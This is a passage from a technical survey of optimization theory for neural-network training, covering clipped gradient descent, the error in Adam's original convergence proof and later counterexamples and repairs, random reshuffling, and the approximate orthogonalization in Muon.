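steps. The bound doesn't depend on how steep the loss is at the start. For GD with a fixed step size it does. Let M be the longest gradient at any point whose loss is no higher than the starting loss. GD with η = 1/(2(L0 + L1M)) needs at most 4(L0 + L1M)(f(w0) − f*)/ε² steps, and a lower bound shows that the dependence on M is nearly unavoidable. The proof uses two functions. One has walls that rise exponentially, so GD diverges on it unless η is tiny. The other is a long, gentle slope, on which a tiny η makes hardly any progress. Whoever fixes η in advance has to allow for both.

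Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, found errors in the original lower bound and proved a corrected one:

L1M(f(w0) − f* − 15ε²/(16L0)) / (2ε²(ln(L1M/L0) + 1))

With the loss gap of 10 and target of 0.1 from the earlier example, and L0 = L1 = 10, clipped GD needs at most 202,000 steps. If M is 99, so that the curvature can reach 1,000, the lower bound for GD is only about 88,000 steps, and the theorems don't show which method is faster. If M is 10,000, GD needs at least 4.9 million steps in the worst case, so clipping is provably faster. The advantage grows without limit as M increases, which is why Zhang and colleagues call clipped GD arbitrarily faster.

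They illustrated this on x⁴, starting at x = 30 and tuning the step size of both methods. GD reached a gradient of 0.36, and clipped GD reached 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

The theory is weaker for random batches. Zhang and colleagues assume that the error in each batch gradient never exceeds a fixed size, which is stricter than assuming bounded variance, and prove that clipped SGD needs at most on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. They do not prove a lower bound of that order for SGD without clipping, so their comparison of the two methods is between upper bounds.

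### Clipping in trained networks

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the speed-up. In a smaller, two-layer LSTM, they estimated L0 = 5 and L1 = 10 along the clipped run and L0 + L1M = 25 along the GD run. From these values, the theory predicts that GD's gradients end up 5 times as large as those of clipped GD, but the measured ratio was about 3.

That is fairly good agreement, but the step sizes are very different. The clipped run used a learning rate of 10 and a threshold of 0.25, so its steps could be up to 2.5 long. With the estimated constants, the theorem allows a learning rate of 0.02 and steps up to 0.01 long. GD's loss also fell steadily in this test while its gradient did not shrink, so a theorem about small gradients doesn't capture that progress.

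Crawshaw and colleagues tested the bound on two Transformers, one trained on Wikipedia text and the other to translate German into English. The curvature estimates again rose with the gradient, as relaxed smoothness allows. But clipping did not help SGD with momentum on the translation task, because the best settings hardly ever triggered it. The training loss was 2.80 without clipping and 2.81 with it, while Adam reached 1.43. Clipping did lower SGD's training loss on an LSTM and an image network.

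One likely reason is that the constants vary within a network. Crawshaw and colleagues plotted individual weights from the translation model and found very different values of L0 and L1, especially across layers. Clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one factor, so it can't correct for such differences. They therefore proposed a bound for each coordinate j,

|∂ⱼf(v) − ∂ⱼf(w)| ≤ (L0ⱼ/√d + L1ⱼ|∂ⱼf(w)|)·‖v − w‖,

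for points no further apart than 1 divided by the largest L1ⱼ. Here ∂ⱼf is the slope along weight j and d is the number of weights. Under this assumption they prove convergence for a method that averages past gradients and then moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its average. A huge gradient can't cause a huge step, so the method needs no clipping.

Adam also rescales each weight's gradient, and the next section covers its theory. When Crawshaw and colleagues trained a 16-layer GPT-2 model using Adam with clipping, the gradient was clipped on every batch, but the final training loss was 2.79, compared with 2.76 without clipping.

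### Other ceilings

The linear bound L0 + L1‖∇f(w)‖ is a convenience, and Zhang and colleagues note that a positive correlation between curvature and gradient would be enough. Qi (2026), in *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality*, lists several later conditions, including ℓ-smoothness, which lets the curvature bound be a more general increasing function of the gradient norm. Qi's own condition bounds the error of a linear approximation to the loss by a power of the distance moved plus a constant. Qi claims this only for a bounded region of weights and for losses that grow in a suitable way.

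The bound on curvature can also depend on the loss. For f(x) = x⁴, the curvature 12x² equals 12√f(x), so a loss-based bound is exact. The relaxed bound is much looser near the minimum. At x = 0.1 it allows a curvature of 1.79, while the true value is 0.12. Wu and colleagues' proof for logistic regression, described in the previous section, relied on a loss-based bound, because in that problem the sharpness never exceeds the loss. Such a bound falls as training reduces the loss. For a language model, whose loss stays well above zero, it would fall only part of the way.

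### A bound for each layer, measured on NanoGPT

*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* gives each layer its own constants. Write wᵢ for the weights of layer i and ∇ᵢf for the part of the gradient that belongs to them. The assumption is

‖∇ᵢf(w) − ∇ᵢf(v)‖ ≤ (L0ᵢ + L1ᵢ‖∇ᵢf(w)‖)·‖wᵢ − vᵢ‖ for every layer i

with lengths measured in norms that suit each layer's matrix. The thesis applies this to Muon and Scion, which move each layer by a set length at every step. For the version without gradient noise, it proves convergence when that length is ‖∇ᵢf‖/(L0ᵢ + L1ᵢ‖∇ᵢf‖). If L0ᵢ is zero, the length is simply 1/L1ᵢ.

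The researchers trained NanoGPT, an open GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights, on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They used a variant of Scion for 5,000 steps, with constant step sizes that other researchers had already tuned. After each step, they divided the change in each layer's gradient by the distance the layer had moved. They then fitted L0ᵢ and L1ᵢ to these ratios, with an extra penalty for underestimates.

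The fit was close for many layers and looser for a few. For most layers, its relative squared error was less than a tenth that of the best constant curvature. L0ᵢ was about zero in every layer, while L1ᵢ was about 70 in the transformer blocks and 1.3 in the embedding matrix, which turns words into vectors.

| Part of the network | Fitted L1 | Implied step size, 1/L1 | Tuned step size |
|---|---|---|---|
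| Transformer blocks | 70 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Embedding matrix | 1.3 | 0.77 | 1.08 |

*Gluon* (Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this work, called the implied and tuned values almost the same. The thesis claims only that the theory captures their relative sizes. The differences between layers and the near-zero L0ᵢ persisted in models with 355 and 774 million weights. When the researchers repeated the measurement with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, L1 was 20 to 30 times smaller for the embedding matrix than for other layers. The tuned step sizes differ by a factor of 60, so this test supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

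The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measurement depends on the step size it is supposed to predict. Scion moves layer i by a fixed length tᵢ, so each ratio is the change in the gradient divided by tᵢ. By the triangle inequality, two gradients of similar length can't differ by more than about twice that length. The measured ratios therefore satisfy the bound with L0ᵢ = 0 and L1ᵢ = 2/tᵢ for practically any loss, and the implied step size can't be much below half the one in use.

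Batch noise narrows the range further, because the two gradients in each ratio come from different random batches. If both were mostly noise, they would be nearly independent and would differ by about 1.4 times their length. The implied step sizes would then be about 0.7 times those in use, whatever the shape of the loss. That gives 0.013 and 0.76, close to the fitted values of 0.014 and 0.77. Fitting the constants on runs with badly tuned step sizes would help separate the two explanations. A smaller test on CIFAR-10 removed the noise by using full-batch gradients. L1 was still about a hundred times smaller for the final layer than for the others, but that run also used steps of fixed length.

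### Constants from one run

In all of these measurements, the researchers estimated the constants from a run that had already happened, so an engineer who wants to use 1/L1ᵢ as a step size has to train first. The thesis suggests collecting the statistics during an AdamW run and using them as a starting point for tuning Scion, which would make the measurement useful even if the exact values are off. *Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for (L0, L1)-smooth Problems* (2026) estimates the constants during the run. It maintains a region of possible pairs (L0, L1) and, after an unsuccessful step, discards pairs that are too small. The constants don't have to be known in advance, but the theory still assumes that a valid pair exists.

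For real networks, there may be no constants L0 and L1 that satisfy the condition. The smallest deep network, with loss (ab − 1)²/2, is again an example. At a = 100 and b = 0.01, the loss and the gradient are both zero, while the curvature is about 10,000. Increasing a while keeping b = 1/a raises the curvature without limit and leaves the gradient at zero, so no L0 is large enough. Bounds based on the gradient of each coordinate or layer fail here too, as do bounds that depend only on the loss, because these gradients and the loss are all zero at a perfect fit. Zhang and colleagues need their condition only near points where the loss is no higher than at the start, but these include every perfect fit. A particular run visits only a small part of the curve ab = 1 and may satisfy the bound with modest constants. The plots can show only that the bound holds along the runs they cover.

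The formal assumption requires the layer-wise bound to hold for all pairs of points, which creates a further problem. If w and v agree on layer i and differ elsewhere, the right side is zero, so the gradient for layer i can't depend on the other layers. But in the two-weight network, the slope along a is (ab − 1)b, which changes with b. The thesis notes that its proofs use the inequality only for consecutive points of a run. Under that reading, the theorem can apply to a real network, but whether it does depends on the path that training takes. The fitted value L0ᵢ = 0 also can't hold near an ordinary minimum, where the gradient vanishes but the curvature doesn't.

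The proofs still require the loss to fall, but at the edge of stability it often rises. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem for clipped GD, the product of step size and sharpness never exceeds 0.2, a tenth of the value at which GD becomes unstable on a quadratic. In the noise-free theorem for layers, the loss falls at every step. Sharpness at the edge of stability also climbs after a cut in η, so constants fitted before the cut would probably be too small after it.

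## Adam: bounded gradients, a counterexample and a repaired theorem

Engineers train most large language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced the method with a convergence theorem. The proof contained an error, and a few years later other researchers showed that the theorem itself was false. Repaired theorems now exist, but they don't explain why Adam trains language models so much better than SGD.

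### The update rule

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. If g is the latest batch gradient for that weight, one step is

m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g

v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + τ)

The average m smooths the gradient, and v is a running average of its square. β1 and β2 set how slowly old gradients fade from these averages. With the defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, m averages over roughly the last 10 gradients and v over roughly the last 1,000 squared gradients. The constant τ, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero (Kingma and Ba write it as ε).

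Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam divides m by 1 − β1ᵗ and v by 1 − β2ᵗ at step t. With this correction, the first step moves every weight by η, regardless of the size of its gradient. Without it, the first step would be about 3.2 times as long.

Dividing by √v cancels the scale of the gradient, so multiplying the loss by 1,000 leaves Adam's steps unchanged. A weight whose gradients are always near 0.001 moves as fast as one whose gradients are always near 10. If a weight's gradients keep changing sign, m averages out to nearly zero while √v stays large, so the weight moves slowly.

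### The original theorem and its error

Kingma and Ba analyzed Adam as an online learning algorithm. At each step Adam chooses weights and is then evaluated on a new loss f_t, in practice the loss on the next batch. The regret after T steps is Adam's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight. According to the theorem, the regret per step shrinks like 1/√T. If the batches are random samples of one dataset, Adam's average loss then approaches the best achievable.

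The theorem assumes that every f_t is convex, that its gradient never exceeds a fixed size G at any w, and that any two points Adam visits are within a distance D of each other. It also requires the step size to shrink like 1/√t and β1 to decay towards zero. Kingma and Ba noted that the analysis does not apply to non-convex problems, so even a correct proof would not have covered neural networks.

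The error is visible with a single weight and β1 = 0. Let w* be the best fixed point. Squaring the distance to w* after one step and rearranging gives

g_t(w_t − w*) = (√v_t/2η_t)·[(w_t − w*)² − (w_{t+1} − w*)²] + η_t·g_t²/(2√v_t)

By convexity, the left side is at least the regret of step t. Now sum over all steps. Bounded gradients keep the sum of the last terms to the order of √T. If √v_t/η_t were constant, the squared distances would cancel in pairs. It isn't, so each step leaves a remainder of

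½(√v_t/η_t − √v_{t−1}/η_{t−1})·(w_t − w*)²

Kingma and Ba replaced the squared distance with its upper bound D². The remainders then sum to about D²√v_T/(2η_T), which is again of order √T. But the result is a valid bound only if the difference in brackets is never negative. That holds for SGD, because v is constant and the step size shrinks. Adam's v can fall once a large gradient has faded from the average, and if √v falls by a larger factor than η, the difference is negative.

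Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, identified this mistake, along with problems in two of the lemmas.

### When bounded gradients contradict convexity

Many older proofs for SGD also assumed bounded gradients. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *SGD and Hogwild! Convergence Without the Bounded Gradients Assumption* that this contradicts strong convexity, which these proofs often assume too. A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least some fixed μ > 0 in every direction. The simplest example is f(x) = (μ/2)x², whose gradient μx grows without limit.

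The same conflict arises for every strongly convex loss. Strong convexity implies the PL inequality, so if the average squared size of the batch gradients never exceeds σ², then

2μ(f(w) − f*) ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ σ²

and the loss can't be higher than f* + σ²/(2μ) anywhere. But strong convexity also forces the loss to be at least f* + (μ/2)‖w − w*‖². The two statements clash as soon as w is further than σ/μ from the minimum. A theorem that makes both assumptions on the whole space therefore applies to no loss at all.

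Confining the weights to a bounded region removes the contradiction. For example, x²/2 has μ = 1, and its gradient is at most 10 in magnitude when |x| ≤ 10. But plain SGD may not stay in such a region. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with two batch losses, w²/2 and w. If SGD starts at 0 and draws the second loss t times in a row, which has probability 1/2ᵗ, it moves left at every step. If the step sizes sum to infinity, there is no limit to how far it can go.

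A bound that follows from smoothness can replace the bounded-gradient assumption. If each batch loss is convex and L-smooth, the average squared gradient is at most 4L(f(w) − f*) + N, where N is twice the average squared gradient at the minimum. This bound grows with the loss, as the squared gradient does on a quadratic, and is enough to prove that SGD converges on strongly convex losses.

Kingma and Ba's theorem assumes convexity but not strong convexity, so its assumptions can all hold at once. Logistic regression satisfies the bound on gradients, but linear regression with squared error does not, and neither does the smallest deep network, because the derivative of its loss with respect to a is (ab − 1)b, which is unbounded.

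### A cycle of three gradients

Reddi and colleagues also showed that Adam can fail when all of these assumptions hold. Their losses are linear on [−1, 1], and a weight that steps outside the interval returns to the nearest end. The slopes cycle through C, −1, −1. With C = 4, the three losses add up to 2w, so the best point is −1. As in the proof, β1 = 0 and β2 = 1/(1 + C²) = 1/17. After a few cycles, v settles into a repeating pattern. The table gives each move in units of the step size, with a larger β2 and SGD for comparison.

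| Gradient | v, β2 = 1/17 | Adam's move | v, β2 = 0.99 | Adam's move | SGD's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.12 | −1.03 | 6.05 | −1.63 | −4 |
| −1 | 1.83 | +0.74 | 6.00 | +0.41 | +1 |
| −1 | 1.05 | +0.98 | 5.95 | +0.41 | +1 |
| Whole cycle | | +0.69 | | −0.81 | −2 |

With β2 = 1/17, v is almost entirely the latest squared gradient. Adam divides the gradient of 4 by about 3.9 and the last gradient of −1 by about 1, so each step depends on little more than the gradient's sign. Two of the three steps in each cycle go right, so Adam moves right overall. With η = 0.01, it travels from −1 to +1 in about 290 cycles and stays there. The total loss over a cycle is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 at +1 and −2 at −1, so regret grows by about 4 per cycle and average regret does not approach zero. Immediately after the large gradient, √v drops from 3.9 to 1.4, which is the kind of drop that the original proof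 overlooked.

With β2 = 0.99, v barely changes during a cycle. Adam therefore divides all three gradients by nearly the same number, which roughly preserves their relative sizes, and the net move is to the left. For C = 4 and β1 = 0, the net move changes direction at a β2 of about 0.32.

A larger β2 does not solve the problem in general. For any fixed β1 and β2 with β1 < √β2, Reddi and colleagues construct a sequence on which Adam fails. The slope is C once every C steps and −1 otherwise, and C is large enough for v to decay between the large gradients. In one of their tests, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99 ended at the wrong end of the interval. Adam can also fail when the slopes are drawn at random instead of in a cycle. These failures can occur with the default settings, which satisfy β1 < √β2.

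AMSGrad, the proposed fix, divides by the square root of the largest v seen so far. With a shrinking step size η, √v/η therefore never falls, and average regret provably goes to zero if β1 also decays. On the cycle above, AMSGrad would divide every gradient by 3.9 and move left. It reached a lower training loss than Adam on a small image network in the paper's tests, but Adam remained far more popular.

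### Choosing the problem before the settings

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, asked why Adam works at settings for which Reddi and colleagues had proved failure. They attributed this to the order in which the settings and the problem are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fixed β1 and β2 first and then chose a problem on which Adam fails. The length of that problem's cycle, which corresponds to the number n of batches in the dataset, depends on β1 and β2, so β2 = 0.99 and β2 = 0.9999 need different problems. Engineers start with a dataset and batch size and then tune β1 and β2, so they need only settings that work for their particular problem. Such settings exist for the cycle with C = 4.

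Zhang and colleagues proved that such settings exist for a broad class of problems. They assume that every batch loss fᵢ is L-smooth and that

Σ‖∇fᵢ(w)‖² ≤ D1‖∇f(w)‖² + D0 at every w,

where the sum runs over the n batches. Bounded variance is the case D1 = n. A larger D1 lets the noise grow with the gradient, as it does in linear regression. The theorem needs neither convexity nor bounded gradients. If β1 < √β2, β2 is above a threshold that depends on the problem, and the step size shrinks like one over the square root of the step count, then the smallest gradient seen so far falls to a level set by D0. When D0 is zero, which corresponds to interpolation, the gradient falls to zero.

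The proof depends on how much a single gradient affects its own denominator. In the three-step cycle, the gradient of 4 increases v in the same step that Adam divides it by √v, which cancels most of its extra size. Each squared gradient enters v with a weight of only 1 − β2, so when β2 is close to 1, the denominator hardly changes with the current batch, and the average step points roughly along the true gradient.

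For small β2, the same class contains problems on which Adam diverges to infinity. In one such problem, one batch loss curves steeply upwards, the others curve gently downwards, and the average is x²/(2n). The range of bad settings widens as n grows. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2,500 combinations of β1 and β2. The loss was low for almost every β1 when β2 was large, and about 1.4 times higher when both were small.

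The theorem does not cover the settings in common use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, the extended journal version, give this threshold for data in shuffled order:

1 − β2 ≤ c(1 − β1ⁿ)/n^5.5, with c at most 1

With 100 batches, 1 − β2 must be below 10⁻¹¹, whereas the default is 0.001. With β1 = 0.9, the default β2 meets the condition only if the dataset has one or two batches. The journal version describes the condition as sufficient and does not claim that the exponent is tight. So far, the theorem establishes that a suitable β2 exists, but not that anyone trains with one.

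It does predict a useful trend for engineers. Smaller batches mean a larger n and therefore call for a larger β2. The journal version cites a tuning study of a language model with 1.2 billion weights, in which the best β2 was 0.999 at a batch size of 64, 0.99 at 1,024 and 0.95 from 2,048 upwards. It also cites a rule from another study that when the batch size changes from B1 to B2, β2 should be raised to the power B2/B1, so that the running average covers about the same number of examples. Applied to the β2 of 0.95 at 2,048, the rule gives 0.998 at 64, close to the 0.999 found by tuning.

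Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, strengthened the counterexample. The original needs β1 < √β2, and its large slope has to grow as β1 or β2 approaches 1. Theirs repeats the slopes 2 + δ, −1, −1 and works for every β1 and β2 below 1, provided δ is small enough for the chosen settings. It also works against AdamW and Muon. Their formulas imply that at the default settings, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, this cycle sends Adam to the wrong end of the interval only if δ is below about 0.00005. The average regret is two thirds of δ, so the failure adds less than 0.00004 per step on losses of size 1.

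### Weaker assumptions since 2022

Most recent proofs don't assume convexity and aim to show that the gradient becomes small, as in the theory of GD and SGD. Défossez and colleagues (2022) covered non-convex smooth losses and every β1 below β2, but still assumed bounded gradients. This assumption is a bigger problem for Adam theory than for SGD theory. As Zhang and colleagues argue, it rules out the runaway growth that occurs when β2 is too small, so the proof can't distinguish good settings from bad ones.

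Li, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie (2023) assumed a form of relaxed smoothness and proved, rather than assumed, that gradients stay bounded along Adam's path. Zhang and colleagues object that the number of steps in this result is proportional to 1/τ, which is 100 million at the default, and that the noise must still have bounded variance or meet a stronger condition. They also object that several proofs from 2024 and 2025 need a separate variance bound for every weight and require β1 and β2 to be set according to the planned number of training steps, which practitioners rarely do. The 2026 theorem avoids all of these requirements, and its bound does not depend on τ, but it requires β2 to be extremely close to 1.

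These results bound the gradient or the loss. Proofs that the weights themselves converge are much rarer. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) lists such proofs for strongly convex losses, for regions around a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and for losses with the KL property, which generalises the PL inequality.

Even when the weights converge, they can converge to a point other than the minimum. Heilman and Mohanty cite a 2025 theorem by Dereich and colleagues that, on strongly convex quadratic losses with random data, Adam reaches the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric. The three-step cycle shows the effect of asymmetry, since its gradients have a positive average but most of them are negative.

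### The same rate for Adam and SGD

These results don't explain why anyone would choose Adam over SGD. Li, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie prove that Adam reaches a gradient of size ε with on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradient samples, the same order as SGD. Zhang and colleagues describe their rate as comparable to SGD's. Under smoothness and bounded variance, a better proof could not improve on this order, because the lower bound of Arjevani and colleagues applies to Adam too.

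Schmidt reports in *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* that Adam tends to beat SGD by a wide margin on language benchmarks but not on computer-vision benchmarks. Any explanation therefore has to involve a property of text that images lack.

### Heavy-tailed noise

One possible explanation is the noise in the batch gradients. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are common enough to dominate its averages. Suppose the error in a batch gradient exceeds s with probability 1/s^1.5 for every s above 1. Its variance is then infinite, and so is the noise term η²Lσ²/2 in the analysis of SGD, so no step size guarantees progress under that analysis. SGD moves in proportion to the gradient, so a single bad batch can move the weights far. Adam divides by √v, so a huge gradient can't cause a huge step. If language models have heavier-tailed noise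 than image models, this would explain why Adam helps on text.

If this explanation is right, larger batches should narrow the gap between the two methods, because they average out the noise. Kunstner and colleagues (2023) varied the batch size on a problem where Adam helps and found the opposite. Adam had no advantage with small batches, and the gap grew as the batches got larger. Schmidt concludes that Adam helps while the true gradient is large compared with the noise. A benefit that grows with batch size is important for language-model training, which now uses batches of about 3 million for GPT-3 and around 100 million for more recent models.

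Clipping limits the damage from extreme gradients, but it did not help SGD catch up with Adam on the translation Transformer of Crawshaw and colleagues. This is also hard to reconcile with heavy-tailed noise being the main cause of Adam's advantage. Neither experiment shows that the noise in language models has light tails, and clipping may still prevent occasional training failures.

### Signs and rare words

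With very large batches and little noise, Adam resembles sign descent, a much simpler method that moves every weight by exactly η against the sign of its gradient. Adam reduces to sign descent when β1, β2 and τ are zero. Schmidt reports that sign descent with momentum behaves much like Adam when the gradients are exact.

Sign descent has a descent lemma of its own, in which the longest move of any single weight replaces the usual distance. If L∞ is the smoothness constant for that way of measuring, then

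f(w⁺) ≤ f(w) − η‖∇f(w)‖₁ + η²L∞/2

where ‖∇f(w)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. This sum is large compared with the ordinary length of the gradient when many weights have small slopes, and that is when sign descent has an advantage. The advantage depends on how the weights line up with the curvature. In one of Schmidt's examples, a quadratic with four weights, L∞ rises from 201 to 400 when the valley no longer runs parallel to the axes.

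Kunstner and colleagues (2024) traced the many small gradient components in language models to word frequency. A few words, such as "the", are very common, but most are rare. The loss is an average over the training text, so a rare word contributes very little to the gradient, even if the model predicts it badly.

A toy model shows the effect. Each word has a single weight w, starting at 0, and contributes p(w − 1)²/2 to the loss, where p is the word's frequency. The word "the" has a frequency of 0.05, and a rare word has a frequency of one in a million. GD with η = 1/0.05 = 20 learns "the" in one step, and would diverge if η were above 40. At η = 20, the error for the rare word takes about 35,000 steps to halve. Sign descent with η = 0.01 brings both weights to their targets in 100 steps. One rare word hardly affects the loss, but if rare words together make up half of the text, GD leaves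 half of the loss almost unchanged.

Kunstner and colleagues tested this account on images by giving a vision dataset labels with the same uneven frequencies, and Adam outperformed SGD there too. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between language and vision benchmarks, which differ in many other ways. The account also fits the batch-size experiment, because larger batches remove noise but don't make rare words more common.

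Adam's insensitivity to gradient size therefore explains both its failure on the three-step cycle and its success with rare words. It fails on the cycle because it discards the information that one gradient is four times as large as the others, but the difference in scale it discards on text only reflects how often a word occurs. Large batches also make the failure less likely. Schmidt notes that the sign of a batch gradient is a biased estimate of the sign of the true gradient, and that the bias shrinks as the batch grows.

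The convergence theorems for Adam do not account for word frequency, and their worst cases are as hard for Adam as for SGD. A theorem that separated the two methods would have to assume something about the data, such as how unevenly its labels are distributed. It would then have to show that the uneven frequencies slow SGD down in a real Transformer, where words share most of their weights, whereas the toy model assumes they share none.

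## Random reshuffling and Muon: proofs about a simplified version of the algorithm

The Adam theorems in the previous section describe the update that engineers run, even if the settings differ, but many other theorems describe a simplified algorithm. Proofs about SGD usually assume independent draws from the dataset, although real code shuffles it. Proofs about Muon often assume an exact matrix operation that the code only approximates.

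### Drawing examples or shuffling them

At each step, textbook SGD picks one of the n training examples at random, regardless of which it has already used. Schmidt's tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* lists 15 such draws from five examples, in which example 3 comes up five times, including four in a row, and example 5 only once, on the last draw. With a large dataset, n independent draws miss about 37% of the examples on average. Random reshuffling instead uses every example once per pass, in a new random order each time.

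The usual proof for SGD replaces the average of the batch gradient with the true gradient at every step. With shuffling, the two are guaranteed to be equal only at the start of a pass. Suppose the training set has two examples, with losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2. The training loss is their average, (w² + 1)/2, and its gradient is w. If a pass begins with the first example, the second step must use the second example's gradient, w + 1, which differs from the true gradient by 1.

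The bias helps, though, because the errors within a pass largely cancel. A pass that starts at w ends, after its two steps, at (1 − η)²w ± η², whereas each independent draw adds ±η. At η = 0.1, the average excess loss settles at 0.026 for textbook SGD and, measured at the ends of passes, at 0.00015 for random reshuffling.

The cancellation is incomplete because the weights move during the pass. One way to limit the damage is to treat the whole pass as a single GD step of size nη, which has to be at most about 1/L. That leads to the condition η ≤ 1/(nL), up to a constant. Mishchenko and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2020 for examples whose losses are all convex and L-smooth. Let D be the distance from the starting point to the minimum, σ² the variance of the gradients at the minimum and K the number of passes. Leaving out constants, the bounds on the excess loss are

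textbook SGD: D²/(ηnK) + ησ²

random reshuffling: D²/(ηnK) + η²nLσ²

The reshuffling bound is lower, but it has been proved only for step sizes η below 1/(nL). With n = 50,000 examples and L = 100, that means a step size below 0.0000002.

### Runs with few passes

Shuffling compares better for strongly convex losses. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) gives the error after T steps as order n/T² with reshuffling and 1/T without it. Since T = nK, the ratio is 1/K, so after 100 passes the error with reshuffling should be a hundredth of textbook SGD's.

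These rates leave out their dependence on the condition number κ = L/μ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Safran and Shamir showed in 2021 that, in the worst case, reshuffling brings no significant gain until the number of passes exceeds κ. A rough calculation gives the same threshold. In the flattest direction, a step of size η removes a fraction ημ of the error, so K passes of n steps get close to the minimum only if η is at least about 1/(μnK). In the sharpest direction, the errors within a pass cancel only if η is below about 1/(nL). Both conditions can hold only if K is at least about κ.

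*Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow* (2025) points out that neural networks usually have a large κ and that engineers train them for few passes. Schmidt cites 60 passes as a common choice for ImageNet, a large image dataset. The 2025 paper studies the simpler case in which every pass uses the same order, and finds that training is slow on badly conditioned problems when passes are few. A bad order can be far worse than random draws. If the dataset contains 500 copies of the first example above followed by 500 copies of the second, then at η = 0.1 every pass ends near w = −1, with an excess loss of 0.5.

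Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the 1/(nL) limit for convex losses, allowing step sizes up to 1/(6L). An extended version, Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, allows any step size below 2/L. Away from that limit, and again without constants, the bound is

D²/(ηnK) + min(1, ηnL)·ησ²

This is never worse than the bound for textbook SGD, however few the passes.

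The proof compares the real pass with an imaginary one in which two examples trade places. The two runs use different examples at only two steps. On a convex smooth loss, a gradient step with η below 2/L never moves two points further apart, so the runs stay close for the rest of the pass, however long it is. Without convexity they can separate. On the loss −w²/2, each step multiplies the distance between them by 1 + η, so at η = 0.01 the distance grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. Liu's theorem assumes convexity, so it doesn't cover neural networks. It also bounds the loss at an average of all the weights visited during training, while engineers usually keep the final weights.

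Even for convex losses, the theorem doesn't explain why shuffling converges faster in practice. With 50,000 examples, L = 100 and η = 0.001, ηnL is 5,000, so the minimum in the formula is 1 and the two bounds are the same. Liu also proves lower bounds that match both formulas up to constants, so no worst-case proof can separate the methods at that step size. If both use their best step sizes, reshuffling has the better bound only after nL²D²/σ² passes, which is 50,000 if σ equals LD and 56 if σ is 30 times larger. Any advantage at ordinary step sizes must come from properties of real datasets that these assumptions leave out.

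Language models often go through their training text only once, which nearly removes the mismatch. If the text is a random sample, each unseen example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on new text, so a single pass is textbook SGD on that loss, though not on the training loss.

### Muon's update

Muon came out of speedrunning, in which engineers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, published the method without a convergence proof. Adam adjusts each weight separately, but Muon treats the weights of a layer as one matrix W. If G is the latest batch gradient for that layer, one step is

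M ← βM + (1 − β)G

W ← W − η·orth(M)

where orth(M) is the orthogonal matrix closest to M. Every matrix stretches space by certain factors, its singular values, along a set of perpendicular directions. The closest orthogonal matrix keeps the directions and sets all the factors to 1, as *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) explains. If M has singular values 3 and 0.1, the plain momentum step is 30 times longer in one direction than in the other, but Muon moves equally far in both. Muon thus does to singular values what sign descent does to individual gradient entries.

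*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a result that Muon was twice as compute-efficient as AdamW in large-scale language-model training. But Schmidt cites a 2025 benchmark in which the speed-ups of newer optimizers were smaller than claimed and shrank as models grew.

Computing orth(M) exactly takes a singular value decomposition, which is too slow to run at every step. Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration instead. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which brings every singular value to 1 or below, and then repeats

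X ← 3.4445X − 4.775(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

five times. This takes only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Each repetition keeps the directions and turns every singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵. The table follows several values through five repetitions.

| Singular value after scaling | After five iterations | Exact result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
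| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 1.12 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 1 |

Jordan and colleagues chose the coefficients to raise small singular values quickly, so the values don't settle at 1. According to *Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials* (2025), final values between 0.7 and 1.2 do no harm in small models. Very small singular values grow only about 3.4 times per iteration, so they are still far below 1 after five iterations.

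### Proofs for the approximate step

Most of the early convergence proofs for Muon, including those of Li and Hong, Kovalev, and Riabinin and colleagues, assume that the algorithm computes the orthogonal matrix exactly. In October 2025, Kim and Oh analysed a finite number of Newton–Schulz steps for a single weight matrix. *Beyond the Ideal* (Shulgin, Alrashed and colleagues, 2025) analyses any approximation whose error is at most δ, where the error is the largest singular value of the difference between the approximate and exact updates.

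For exact gradients, the argument is the descent lemma with two corrections. The approximate step can be up to 1 + δ times as long as the exact one, and it can lose a fraction δ of the progress:

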